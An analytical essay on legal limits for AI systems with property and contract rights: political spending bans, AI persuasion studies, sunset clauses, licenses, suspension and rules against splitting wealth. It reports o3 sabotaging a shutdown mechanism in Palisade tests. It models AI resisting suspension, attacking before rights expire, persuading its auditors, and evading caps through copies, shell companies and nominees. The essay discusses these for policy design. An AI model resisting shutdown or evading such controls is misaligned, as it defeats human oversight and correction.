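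The initiative is written as a limit on corporate powers rather than on speech. A corporation has only the powers that state law gives it, and the initiative's supporters say a state can decline to give it the power to spend on politics. The draft revoked all the powers that Montana had granted corporations, then granted back those a business needs, leaving out political spending (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). Out-of-state corporations could not spend on politics in Montana either. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose paper helped inspire the plan, told Mabie (2026) that no court has ever said a state must grant this power (*After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*).

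Opponents sued in federal court on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The plaintiffs include the Frontier Institute and the state Republican Party, which relies on corporate money for its independent spending. They argue that the law bans speech and that its terms are vague. In August, the magazine Reason had criticized Hawaii's version for reclassifying political speech as a power that the state can revoke (*Hawaii's end run around 'Citizens United' faces a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026).

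This objection is serious because the majority in *Citizens United* wrote that a state may not demand that a corporation give up free speech in return for advantages such as limited liability. Montana voters passed a similar ban on corporate election spending in 1912, after mining magnates known as the Copper Kings had corrupted the state's politics, and the Supreme Court struck it down a century later.

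In mid-November, Montana's attorney general said his office would not defend the state's new political spending measure (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*). Unless the court blocks it, the law will take effect on January 1, 2027. In May 2026, Hawaii's governor signed a similar law, Act 11, which is due to take effect in July 2027. Two lawsuits are challenging Act 11, and one judge is considering requests in both cases to block it (Wing, 2026, *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*). In March, supporters in 23 states were working on similar limits (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*).

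The theory is stronger for AI because a legislature that gave AI systems property and contract rights could leave out political spending from the start, whereas Montana took away a power its companies already had. Even a defeat for Montana might not settle the question for AI, since a court could base its ruling on the speech rights of the people who had joined together in a company. A victory would support similar limits on AI, especially if an AI acted through a company.

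In Montana's debate, the state's Chamber of Commerce made a corporate version of the procedural argument, objecting that a family farm or restaurant could not respond publicly to a ballot initiative aimed at it, Ballotpedia reported. A farm's owners can still vote and spend their own money to oppose the initiative, but an AI under the same rule would have no owner to speak for it.

Montana also considered a penalty that would suit AI. A proposed constitutional amendment, described in the Montana Secretary of State's *Proposed 2026 ballot issues*, would have voided forbidden political spending and withdrawn the spender's state privileges until a legislative process restored them. For an AI, this could mean losing the right to make new contracts, which would hurt a rich AI more than most fines. But legislators would decide whether to restore the rights of an AI that had opposed them, and they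 might be tempted to refuse.

Any such ban must also define which companies count as AI-controlled. Maine tried to ban election spending by companies in which a foreign government owned 5% or more, but a federal court permanently blocked important parts of the law in 2026 (Erikson, 2026, *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court*). A similar threshold for AI shareholders could bar a company from election spending even if all its other owners were human, and would probably face the same challenge. A ban on spending by companies that an AI controls would be easier to defend, although the AI could still try to spend through human nominees.

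### AI companies' money and AI systems' money

Technology companies and investors spent heavily to influence the 2026 elections. The political group Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the state's Democratic primary for attorney general. Humans owned this money and decided how to use it, so a ban on political spending by AI systems would not have stopped any of it. A law like Montana's would restrict the companies but leave their executives free to donate.

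CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes 2026 campaigns that used AI to text with voters, sometimes to persuade them. The campaigns chose the message, so this was also human political activity.

A ban on political spending from AI-held assets would not apply if a company let an AI manage its political budget, because the company would still own the money. The AI might then favor candidates who promised to loosen its own limits. A legislature could require a named human to approve every political payment, but this would do little if the human simply accepted the AI's advice.

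### Influence that costs almost nothing

An AI might not need to spend much if it could persuade people by talking to them. The strongest evidence that it could comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

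The AI systems beat every group of human persuaders, leading ordinary people by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, elite debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000. When 43 of them returned and were coached to compete against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

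The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a rule against false statements might not remove all of the advantage.

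A fourth experiment measured behavior. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

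Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36–42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An AI would therefore gain most from conversations shortly before a vote.

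The experiments also gave the AI a willing audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without one. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

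The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence of large effects outside research studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This is reassuring about chatbots that people use for other purposes, but less so about close votes, because if half of all voters used a chatbot that pushed them in the same direction, a 1-point effect would change the gap between yes and no by about a point.

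Because an AI needs an audience, a spending ban would also be more effective than it first appears. At the pace in the experiments, an AI writes about 1,900 words per conversation. If a million words cost $50 to generate, a million conversations would cost about $100,000, but paying a million voters $5 each to take part would cost $5 million. If the 21-point effect held, about 210,000 of them would change sides on the issue, at least for a while. Views of candidates might be harder to change, but an AI worth $1 billion could easily afford to try. A ban should therefore count payments for attention as political spending, as well as payments for advertisements.

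A spending ban would not stop an AI from persuading people who already have to listen to it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with harmful goals could influence the humans who audit it. A regulator deciding whether to renew a computing license might talk to the AI for hours, and a legislator might use it to draft a bill. Even if the AI's influence on them faded within months, they would already have made their decisions. Officials could reduce the risk by taking evidence from an AI only in writing and having someone who had never spoken to it make the decision.

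The experiment with slower AI suggests a speed limit for conversations with voters. If an AI had to write about politics at a human pace and length, it might persuade each person no better than a skilled debater. It could still hold a million conversations at once, so the law would also have to limit the number of conversations.

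## Expiry dates, renewal and suspension

A legislature that gives AI systems property and contract rights may later want to withdraw those rights. By then the AI systems could be rich, and many people could depend on them for work or supplies. Expiry dates and powers of suspension would make withdrawal easier. But they would also give an AI less reason to trade peacefully, because it might lose everything on a date it knows in advance.

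Under a sunset clause, the law itself expires, so every AI loses its rights at once. A renewable license covers one AI for a fixed term, after which an agency decides whether it may continue. Forfeiture takes rights from an AI that has broken the rules. Suspension stops an AI temporarily while the authorities decide what to do.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
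| Sunset clause | A date | A bad law that would be hard to repeal |
| Renewable license | The end of each term | An AI that has changed or grown stronger since its last review |
| Forfeiture | A proven violation | Deliberate breaches |
| Suspension | Signs of danger | Harm during an investigation |

Salib and Goldstein have proposed forfeiture, under which the law would recognize an AI's contracts and property only while the AI refrained from using its wealth to become more dangerous. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, propose suspension. A draft bill in the Delaware House of Representatives on companies run by AI, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), contains a sunset clause, as many early company charters did. Broadcasters and many professionals need renewable licenses, but nobody seems to have worked out a similar license for an AI's own rights.

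### Whether humans could take rights back

The best argument Salib and Goldstein can think of against granting AI systems rights early is that the decision might be irreversible. If AI systems owned property and did business throughout the economy, people might never agree to take those rights away.

They reply that people would probably want to end it only after something frightening, such as a failed attempt to seize power. The public would then unite against AI systems, and legal rights would do little to stop them. After a terrible crime, it is usually hard to get people to respect the suspect's rights at all. Overriding AI rights would also be less morally serious than overriding human rights, since the purpose of AI rights was to keep humans safe.

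Salib and Goldstein think it better to grant AI systems rights too early than too late. The latest safe time is when the first moderate-power AI arrives, but perhaps nobody will recognize that moment. The best time may be as soon as AI systems can use the rights for their own benefit. AI systems sometimes make foolish bargains, as children do. For example, one customer talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

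The reply is convincing about a visible disaster, but the dominance condition also covers an AI that becomes too powerful without breaking the law. An AI that quietly bought up data centers for twenty years might never frighten people enough to unite them. The reply also weakens the case for AI rights, because an AI would have less reason to rely on rights that humans could easily cancel in a panic.

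A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, so it can end without a disaster prompting them to repeal it. Opponents of a permanent law usually have to win votes in two chambers and get the governor's or president's signature to repeal it, so its supporters can save it by winning at any one stage. To renew an expiring law, its supporters have to win at every stage. An AI with a few powerful allies might therefore be able to block a repeal but not secure an extension.

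### The end-date problem

A known expiry date can end cooperation long before the date arrives. In the smaller of Salib and Goldstein's invented games, trade earns each side 4 points per round, attacking a peaceful opponent earns 10, and mutual attack earns each side 2. Suppose an AI's rights last exactly ten rounds and an attacker keeps what it has already earned.

In the tenth round, each side would rather attack for 10 points than trade for 4, so both attack and get 2. In the ninth round, trade is worth 4 points plus the 2 they expect from the tenth, which is still less than the 10 for attacking. The same is true in every earlier round. Both sides therefore attack at the start and get 2 points each, although ten rounds of trade would have earned each of them 40.

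Salib and Goldstein use backward induction to argue against giving AIs only a right not to be deleted. If an AI expects humans to withdraw the right eventually, both sides will attack from the beginning. A sunset clause on contract and property rights could have the same effect.

People do not always reason this way. In experiments with similar games, players often cooperate until shortly before the end. But a capable AI might work backward more reliably than people do, and an attack in the last year would be no less dangerous than one in the first.

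If an attacker would lose its savings, three rounds of trade can earn more than an attack, even if both sides know which round is the last. But savings deter an attack only if the AI expects to keep them. If its property rights expire along with its contract rights, it will lose its savings on that date whether it attacks or not. A sunset clause should therefore stop new contracts but let the AI keep the property it already has.

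A reward for leaving peacefully would also work. If the AI gets R points for reaching the expiry date without attacking, it compares 4 + R with 10 in the last round, so R must be more than 6. The reward might be enough computing time to pursue its goals on a small scale. The AI would have to trust humans to deliver the reward after its rights had ended. Humans would have some reason to do so, because other AI systems they still dealt with would notice how they had treated the first one.

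The problem is also smaller while AI systems are weak. If a failed attack earns nothing, an AI with a 30% chance of success expects only 3 points from attacking, so it prefers to trade even in the last round. It prefers to attack once its chance passes 40%. Sunset clauses therefore work best in the first years of AI rights, when legislators also have the most to learn. But an AI that is weak when the law passes might be strong when the law expires, so the legislature should decide on an extension while it can still safely refuse one.

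### Renewal by chance and by conduct

A renewable license has no known last round. Suppose each license lasts k rounds, and the AI has a chance q of renewal at the end of each term. A new license is then worth V = 4k/(1 − q) points, counting later renewals. The AI is most tempted to attack in the last round of a term, when it has the least left to lose. It will keep trading if

4 + qV > 10.

The table gives the chance of renewal that the AI needs, first without a levy and then if the government takes half of its gains.

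| Length of license | Chance of renewal needed, no levy | Chance of renewal needed, 50% levy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 60% | 80% |
| 5 rounds | 23% | 44% |
| 10 rounds | 13% | 29% |

An untaxed AI with a five-round license would thus keep the peace even with a three-in-four chance of being refused renewal. But the figures assume that humans keep the peace too, and that an AI gets nothing after a refusal and cannot fight back. The last assumption is the doubtful one, because an AI that has just lost its license has no future trade to protect and could use a notice period to attack. The agency would have to stop the AI at the moment of refusal, or leave it something it would lose by attacking.

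Uncertain renewal can prevent a war without preventing fraud. If an AI has the same chance of renewal however it behaves, cheating does not put its license at risk. The agency can deter some violations by lowering that chance when it catches one. Suppose a five-round license has a 90% chance of renewal, which makes a new one worth 200 points. If the agency cut the chance to 50% after catching a violation, the AI would lose 80 points. If it caught one violation in five, the expected loss would be 16 points, or four rounds of trade, so the AI would have no reason to commit a violation worth less than that.

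To satisfy the dominance condition, the agency would have to measure an AI's wealth and abilities often, as well as review its conduct, because a patient AI could behave perfectly until it was strong enough to do without a license. In an economy growing at 10% a year, an AI that doubled its wealth annually would multiply its share of all wealth by 1.8 in one year and by almost 20 in five. Shorter licenses would let the agency catch this growth sooner, but they require the AI to be more confident of renewal. The agency could keep licenses short and still provide that confidence by making renewal nearly automatic for any AI that obeyed the rules and stayed below a published size.

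### Delaware's proposed AI companies

The Delaware House of Representatives draft, dated June 2, 2026, shows how time limits might work in practice. It would create a legal entity called an artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. Some agents already do similar work. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes one called Luna that makes decisions about stock and prices at a small San Francisco store and hires its employees. Delaware's choice would be unusually influential because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there.

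AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised program in which the state exempts participants from some rules so they can test something new. Only an organization formed under Delaware law could apply. It would have to describe the risks to the public, explain how it would wind the business down, prove it had enough capital and swear it could shut the AI down. A committee with ten voting members, including the state's Attorney General and Chief Justice, would normally decide within 30 days. Nobody could appeal the decision.

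The applicant would become the AIC's only member, the equivalent of a sole shareholder. The applicant would have to put in cash at the start and add more whenever the AIC's funds fell below a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. In return, it would generally not be liable for the AIC's debts, unless it used the AIC for fraud, willfully broke the law or let the AIC act outside its stated purpose.

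The AI would have to keep a signed record of every action it took, and the applicant would have to keep its business records for at least two years after the test. An AIC could carry on any lawful business except banking. These rules protect customers but do little to limit an AIC's wealth. The draft sets a minimum capital requirement but no maximum, and every AIC would pay the same $1,000 annual tax.

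The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately, or order the AIC dissolved, if there were reasonable grounds to believe the applicant had broken the rules or was about to. Conduct harmful to the state's interests would be enough. The applicant could appeal to the committee but not to a court. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, could also dissolve an AIC at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General.

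Each test would have to finish within 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after the state put it into operation, and the whole law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The draft has no procedure for renewing a test. An AIC would have to tell each customer the exact date it expected its test to end, so everyone would know in advance when their dealings under the test were expected to end.

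In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write that the 30-month sunset will give legislators a full record to use in deciding what to do next. Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that without a lawful home in the United States, AI-run businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

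The committee's final report might come too late, as much as six months after the law expired. If the state took the maximum six months to start the program, the sandbox could close on the day the law expired, and the committee would have up to six months after the last test to publish. Interim reports would be optional. The Secretary of State would also chair the committee, and Quinn points out that many of the records would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

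On November 19, 2026, Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature. James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on October 26 to request documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

### Who keeps the profits

An AIC's profits, and anything left after dissolution, would belong to its member. The AI could decide when to pay out profits but could not receive them, because only a human or a Delaware organization can be a member. The member could also retrain the AI, and could dissolve the company at any time. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but under the June draft only the member could sue to enforce the company's rights.

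The AI would therefore be able to trade but have no reason of its own to value that ability. In Salib and Goldstein's model, it would be in the same position as an AI with no rights. Delaware's experiment could show whether an AI can run a business competently and lawfully, but not whether the prospect of future trade makes an AI more peaceful.

With a small change, the state could run a first test of that question. It could require a random half of the members to set aside 5% of profits for computing time that the AI could use as it wished. Regulators could then compare how often the AI managers in each group broke the rules. The results would mean little if the AI systems had no stable goals of their own, but they would be better evidence than invented payoffs.

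The draft does address the risk that a member might empty the company before the test ended and leave customers unpaid. An AIC could not pay out profits if doing so took it below its capital requirement, and some creditors would have three years to claim against assets that the member received after dissolution. A law on AI rights could similarly hold an AI's savings in trust for a few years after its rights expired and release them if no violation came to light, so that the AI would still have something to lose after its last sale.

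### Suspension with due process

Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, have warned that AI rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that US law would permit a shutdown even if an AI had fundamental rights like a human's. They do not recommend building such an AI. They think a ban may be the best plan, but that lawmakers should have a backup.

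Alexander and Simon see no legal difficulty if an AI has only the status of a company, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. The case is harder if the law recognizes the AI as a natural person, with a right to continued existence that no government can revoke. They suggest demanding criteria for this status, such as a persistent identity and a firm inclination to act morally, and think no current system meets them.

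Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between deleting an AI and pausing it. If the authorities save an AI's weights and current state, they can later restart it where it stopped. A pause therefore restricts its liberty without ending its existence. The law already restricts human liberty to protect others, for example by quarantining people with infectious diseases or detaining suspects before trial. A pause might be easier to justify than detention, because a detained person loses part of a limited life. They compare a paused AI to someone in dreamless sleep who does not age. They also note that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which suggests that storage is affordable.

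Under their procedure, a trusted monitoring AI would look for signs of danger and temporarily disable any system that showed them. A board of humans and AI systems would then review the case. While the AI was off, a representative it had chosen in advance could argue for it and appeal. The board would review the case again at regular intervals, and the government might have to show each time that no new technique could make the AI safe. If the AI had already done serious harm, a trial would follow, with a higher standard of proof and deletion as a possible punishment.

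American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing that person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. This test, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), would probably allow a quick first suspension, since a short pause does little lasting harm and the danger could be extreme. The case for more safeguards would grow as the suspension lengthened.

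Alexander and Simon's choice of monitor is less convincing. They suggest Scientist AI, a design from Bengio's organization LawZero for a highly intelligent system with few lasting goals and few ways to affect the world. Giving it the power to disable other AI systems would be a large exception to that second limit. It would be safer, though slower, for the monitor to raise the alarm and for a human to use the switch.

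### Whether an AI would accept suspension

A legal power to suspend an AI is of little use if the AI successfully resists. Alexander and Simon argue that if an AI is guaranteed survival and review, it loses much less by being suspended, and plausibly less than it would lose by fighting suspension.

The invented game gives a rough estimate of when an AI should accept suspension. Suppose an AI expects ten more rounds of trade, worth 40 points in total, and has an even chance of defeating an attempt to suspend it. Resistance earns 10 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or 5 on average. The AI should accept suspension if it has more than a 12.5% chance of returning with its goals and savings intact. If taxes had reduced the value of its future trade to 10 points, it would need more than a 50% chance.

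Keeping the AI's goals intact may be the hardest part of suspension. Alexander and Simon would allow retraining under close court supervision, and compare it to compulsory psychiatric treatment. But the prime-hunting AI would see little difference between deletion and retraining that left it with no interest in primes. It would be more likely to accept suspension if it could refuse retraining and remain in storage until the next review.

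A pause would also harm an AI more than Alexander and Simon suggest when they write that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities. A trustee could look after the AI's savings, but its customers would go elsewhere, and after two years newer systems might do its work better for less.

Officials might also be slow to release a suspended AI, because they would be blamed if it proved dangerous, while few people would notice if a harmless one stayed in storage. One precedent that Alexander and Simon cite is discouraging for the AI. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law that let the state confine sex offenders after their prison sentences if it judged them likely to offend again. Alexander and Simon accept that an endless suspension amounts to deletion, so they suggest requiring the government to justify each extension.

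Alexander and Simon would also have AI systems promise to report themselves if they noticed themselves developing dangerous goals. An AI that trusted the board might report itself, but one that already planned to seize power would not. Such an AI would probably fall outside the scheme anyway, since Alexander and Simon doubt that a system nobody could align would qualify as a person, and they expect it to resist being switched off. Their proposal therefore best suits a mostly trustworthy AI that may be starting to go wrong. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, are concerned with AI systems whose goals already conflict with human goals.

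Some of the same safeguards could still help an AI with only contract and property rights. Under Delaware's draft, officials could stop an AIC on suspicion, without court review or any duty to preserve the AI. The AI would lose no property, because it owns none. If a later law let AI systems keep their profits, the same power would discourage trade in the way the risk of confiscation does, by making future rounds of trade less certain.

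## Copies, shell companies, human nominees and foreign jurisdictions

Every limit on AI wealth applies to an owner, so its effect depends on which entities' assets are counted together. If a wealth cap lets each legal entity hold $10 million, an AI with $10 billion could comply by dividing its fortune among a thousand companies.

A progressive tax has the same weakness. Suppose the government takes 1% of a company's first $10 million each year, 10% of anything between that and $1 billion, and 50% of anything above. A company with $10 billion would pay about $4.6 billion a year. If the same $10 billion were split equally among a thousand companies, they would pay $100 million in total, because each would be in the lowest band.

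Fees are unlikely to prevent splitting. Delaware's draft law would charge each AI-run company $1,000 a year, so a thousand of them would cost $1 million, or 0.01% of the fortune. To deter splitting, the fee would have to match the tax each extra company saves. With a 50% tax on everything above $10 million, that would be $5 million a year, half the assets of a company at the threshold. A fee that high would ruin the small AI businesses the threshold was meant to spare.

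The usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which adds up the assets of entities under common control before applying a limit. It would treat the thousand companies as one owner with $10 billion. But common control is hard to define, and harder to prove, when an AI owner can copy itself, cooperate with other AI systems and act through people or foreign companies.

### Costless splitting and shared defects

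No one seems to have worked out an aggregation rule for AI wealth. The closest research is about who pays when an AI causes harm. Claudio Zucca's *Personhood for AI Entities* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026) treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability, which means that a company's owners do not have to pay its debts. The paper examines when the people behind an AI would still take enough care to prevent accidents.

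Zucca's first concern is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. A company with $10 million can fully compensate the victims if it causes $10 million of harm. If its owner had divided the business among a hundred companies with $100,000 each, the one that caused the harm could pay only 1% of the damage, and the owner would keep the other $9.9 million. A minimum capital requirement does little good, because the owner can still split the business into companies that each hold only the minimum.

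He also worries that many entities may run on the same model. If a thousand companies each have an unrelated 1% chance of an accident each year, an insurer can expect about ten accidents a year and set money aside. If the accidents all come from one defect in a shared model, most years will have none, but one year in a hundred will have a thousand. The developer is in the best position to fix the defect, yet under current law it pays for only a small fraction of the harm.

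Zucca compares the developer to a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Such lenders must keep at least 5% of the risk, but he calculates that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model could not pay. If nobody can check the developer's safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm. Insurance rules that require enough capital to stay solvent with 99.5% probability would not be enough either, because they can leave a company with almost no incentive to prevent rare, shared failures.

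His remedy is to add up liability across entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for the harm. He does not discuss wealth caps or taxes, so applying his results to them is an inference. His point about splitting applies readily, since a rule that treats each entity separately becomes ineffective when entities are cheap to create. Adding up liability gives victims more money to claim, while adding up wealth shows whether an owner has passed a limit. Both require finding out who controls each entity.

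A thousand AI systems built on one model might share a goal as well as a defect. They could then act together without anyone controlling them, and a wealth limit based on common control would miss them.

### What counts as one AI

A legislature could apply its limits to a running copy, a set of weights, a model family, a group with a common goal or a controlling party. Two cases show how these options differ. In one, a hospital and a shipping company each own a copy of the same AI. The copies have never communicated, and the law lets each keep part of its earnings. In the other, models from three developers run a business together and share the profits.

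| Unit | Copies with different owners | Different models that cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Two limits | Three limits | Copies are cheap |
| Set of weights | One limit | Three limits | A small change makes a new set |
| Model family | One limit | Three limits | Unconnected copies share one limit |
| Common goal | One or two, depending on what they want | One limit | Goals are hard to observe |
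| Controlling party | Two limits | One limit if the same party directs them | Control can be secret or absent |

Only the test of a common goal gives a sensible answer in both cases. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain why in *How to Count AIs*, using the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin cares only that one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her own property to Betty before a court can take it. The law should treat the twins as one agent if they share a goal in this way, and as two if they don't.

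The same reasoning applies to a wealth cap. If two copies care only that one of them succeeds, a copy that reaches its cap can pass the next dollar to the other, so separate caps are too generous. If each copy cares only about its own success, a joint cap may be too strict. A $10 million cap on a model family with a million copies would allow $10 per copy, which would give none of them much reason to trade. Whether the cap covers each copy or the whole family therefore affects the participation condition as well as the dominance condition.

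Some evidence indicates that current models take account of their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This suggests that at least some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own. But o3 also behaved differently when the researchers asked it to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself", so these attitudes may depend heavily on wording.

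A court could not easily decide such questions for each AI. Two copies can behave alike while wanting different things. One AI may consist of many short-lived copies spread over several data centers, and its developer may gradually replace all of its weights, instructions and memories.

Control is easier to investigate, because it leaves evidence such as contracts, passwords and payments. A legislature could make control the basic test and presume that copies of one model are a single owner unless they show that they keep separate accounts, do not share memories and do not move money to one another. The hospital's copy and the shipping company's copy could probably show this, but a thousand copies that had divided up one fortune could not.

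The rule would also have to count investments that don't give an AI control. An AI that owned 24% of a thousand companies worth $10 million each would hold $2.4 billion in shares, but a test that counted only stakes of 25% or more would miss all of it. The law could count everything an AI controls, plus its share of everything else it has invested in.

AI systems that cooperate without a common controller would still escape this rule. Of the limits discussed so far, only a second cap, on the total wealth of all AI systems, would cover them, because the regulator would only have to know that an AI owns an asset, not which AI. But if some systems hid their wealth, the regulator would undercount the total, so even this cap requires a good way to tell whether an asset's owner is an AI.

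### Registries and digital identities

Arbel and colleagues propose a type of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and a public cryptographic key. An AI could act for the company only with the matching private key, so a bank could check the AI's authority in a fraction of a second. The AI in charge could issue more limited credentials to other systems, for example one that allowed purchases of up to $100.

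Nobody would have to determine how many AI systems ran an A-corp or whether they were the same ones as yesterday. Arbel and colleagues expect each company to develop a coherent set of goals because every AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything. If an AI gave full control to a system with different goals, that system could spend all the company's money, and no court would reverse the payments. Careful AI managers would therefore share control only with systems that had the same goals, and careless managers would run out of money.

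This is a good reason to expect that AI systems controlling the same company will have similar goals. But a wealth cap also requires that systems with the same goal stay in one company. Competition alone would not ensure this, because a thousand coherent A-corps could all have the same goal.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that AI systems would set up huge numbers of A-corps, because each one would cost money to register and fund, and splitting would get in the way of business. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This argument is persuasive as long as splitting has no legal advantage, but a cap or a progressive tax would create one. In the example above, an AI with $10 billion would save about $4.5 billion a year by splitting into a thousand companies, enough to justify considerable inconvenience.

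The registry could still make an aggregation rule easier to enforce. Because A-corps could give credentials to one another, officials could trace which company acted with another's authority and automatically add those companies' assets together. Tracing credentials would not expose AI systems that merely agreed to help each other, or that pursued the same goal without an agreement.

Most of an A-corp's wealth would not be AI-held, because human owners could take the profits. Arbel and colleagues think some owners would let a successful AI spend part of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. A registry that recorded these budgets separately would show how much money AI systems could spend on their own goals.

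They also think registration would eventually have to be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and some buyers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They would require AI agents to register before taking significant actions, and businesses to check that the agents had registered. A business that did not check might share liability for any harm. The duty could begin in high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

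Other proposals would identify AI systems without giving them a company. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the legal scholar Werbach suggests two tiers of registration. The basic tier would give an AI agent a unique number. The standard tier would also record who was responsible for the agent, what it did, what data it could use and how independently it acted, and would offer legal protections to encourage registration. The European Union already requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register them. ForgeNEX's *Digital Identities for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an advisory council in Estonia has proposed state-backed identities for AI agents.

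An identifying number alone would not help much with wealth limits, because a copy could get a new number. A proposal in AI Frontiers would address this by recording each agent's family tree, including when someone copied it, split it into different versions or merged it with another agent. A regulator could use these records to apply the presumption that copies count together towards a limit.

IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft technical standard, would instead tie each identity to a physical device containing a key that nobody can extract or copy. A thousand false identities would then require a thousand devices. That might stop someone from flooding a website with fake reviewers, but a rich AI could easily afford the devices. If each one cost $50, an AI could divide $10 billion among a thousand identities for $50,000.

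In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) doubt that reputation can govern AI agents built on language models, because the agents lack a stable self for a reputation to attach to. This is a serious objection to relying on an AI's reputation, but a weaker one to relying on a registry of assets, since officials can freeze a bank account without knowing whether the AI that opened it still exists.

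### Human nominees

An AI could also stay under a limit by using nominees, people who own property on paper but hold it for someone else's benefit. Governments try to find the real owners of companies through beneficial-ownership registers, which list the people who ultimately own or control each company.

These registers have large gaps. In Delaware and Wyoming, a person can form a limited liability company without naming its owners in the public filing. Congress created a federal register to collect this information, but Arbel and colleagues note that the Treasury now exempts companies formed in the United States, so only certain foreign companies must report. They propose that every A-corp be required to disclose its owners, and that a sale have no legal effect until the registry records it.

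Even a complete register mainly records what people report. A nominee for an AI could truthfully say that they legally own the shares, and the form would probably have no space for a non-human beneficial owner. To prove that someone else is the real owner, investigators often look at who uses the property, such as who lives in a house. An AI doesn't live anywhere, and if a nominee bought computing time for it, the purchase would look like an ordinary business expense.

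Courts usually refuse to enforce agreements to evade the law, so a nominee could keep an AI's money, and the AI could not sue. The AI would have to pay the nominee enough to make loyalty worth more than theft. Suppose a nominee holds $10 million and values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. An annual fee of $500,000, paid indefinitely, would be worth as much to the nominee as stealing the whole sum, so the AI would have to pay at least 5% of its hidden wealth each year.

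That is a considerable cost, but it is less than the 12.5% wealth tax that would hold an AI's share steady in the earlier example. A legislature could force the AI to pay more for loyalty by promising immunity to nominees who come forward and letting them keep part of the money. Nominees who stay silent for fear of prosecution could then safely report the AI.

A harder case is a person who really owns the property but always follows an AI's advice. A rich admirer might invest as the AI suggested and fund whatever it recommended. With no secret agreement between them, there would be nothing to disclose, and a law that punished people for following an AI's advice would affect everyone who uses an AI to manage savings.

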